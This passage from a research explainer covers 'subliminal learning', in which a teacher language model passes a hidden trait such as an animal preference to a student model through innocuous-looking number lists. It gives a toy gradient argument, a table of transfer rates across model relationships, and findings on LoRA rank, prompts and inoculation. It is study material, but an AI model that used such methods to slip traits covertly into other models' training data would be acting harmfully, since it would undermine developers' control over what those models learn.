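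Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between different models. This suggests that the student isn't inferring anything about the author, as a predictor would from the heading of a web page, since any capable model should be able to make that inference. Their theory instead involves the parameters, and a model with two weights is enough to show the idea. Suppose the teacher starts with weights (0, 0) and learns to output 1 on the input (1, 0), which stands for the question about animals. Its weights become (1, 0), so it also outputs 1 on the input (1, 2), which stands for a list of numbers.

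A student that starts from (0, 0) and learns to output 1 on (1, 2) ends at (0.2, 0.4). Its output on the animal question rises from 0 to 0.2, although it never trained on that question. A student that starts from (0, 1) outputs 2 on (1, 2), so training lowers that output to 1. This student ends at (−0.2, 0.6), and its output on the animal question falls from 0 to −0.2. If a student shares the teacher's start, its weight change never points against the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's weights changed by δ. Training on an input x then moves the student by a positive multiple of (δ·x)x. The dot product of that movement with δ is a positive multiple of (δ·x)², which can't be negative.

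Work from 2026 supports the view that a shared start matters, but not that it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from a dog-loving OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. The student named dogs 5.2% of the time after training on the teacher's numbers, compared with 10.1% before. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran a much larger comparison using small models whose pre-training history is public. They counted how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

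| Student's relation to the teacher | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

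All five rates are well above chance, so some preference can pass between models that share neither their initial weights nor their design. But the usual gain is far smaller, and the medians leave out runs that showed no effect. Richer data may transfer traits better, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary text passed a trait between architectures and lists of numbers did not.

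Researchers disagree about what in the numbers carries the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as effectively a random network, which would explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with an independent random draw, weighted only by how often the teacher had begun a list with each number. In their Pythia models, 40–92% of the transfer survived, compared with 5–36% in their OLMo models. So in at least some networks, part of the signal can be simply how often the teacher produces certain numbers.

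Nief and colleagues argue that the whole effect is an artefact of LoRA. In their tests with wolves, a Qwen student mentioned the animal in 1% of answers after training at rank 2, in 50% at rank 32 and in 10% at rank 512, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student fine-tuned under a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98% of answers under the same prompt, but in under 1% when the prompt called it Qwen. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a Pythia model with plain SGD, so LoRA isn't necessary. The dependence on rank and prompt may still be typical of larger chat models.

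Tan and colleagues' attempts at inoculation also suggest that the student isn't drawing conclusions about a bird-lover. Training prompts about loving owls and about hating them both blocked the transfer, but one about loving birds in general did not. They conclude that the student probably learns to give more weight to the word "owl" itself. Predicting that from the training file would require knowing which model wrote the numbers and which model would learn from them.
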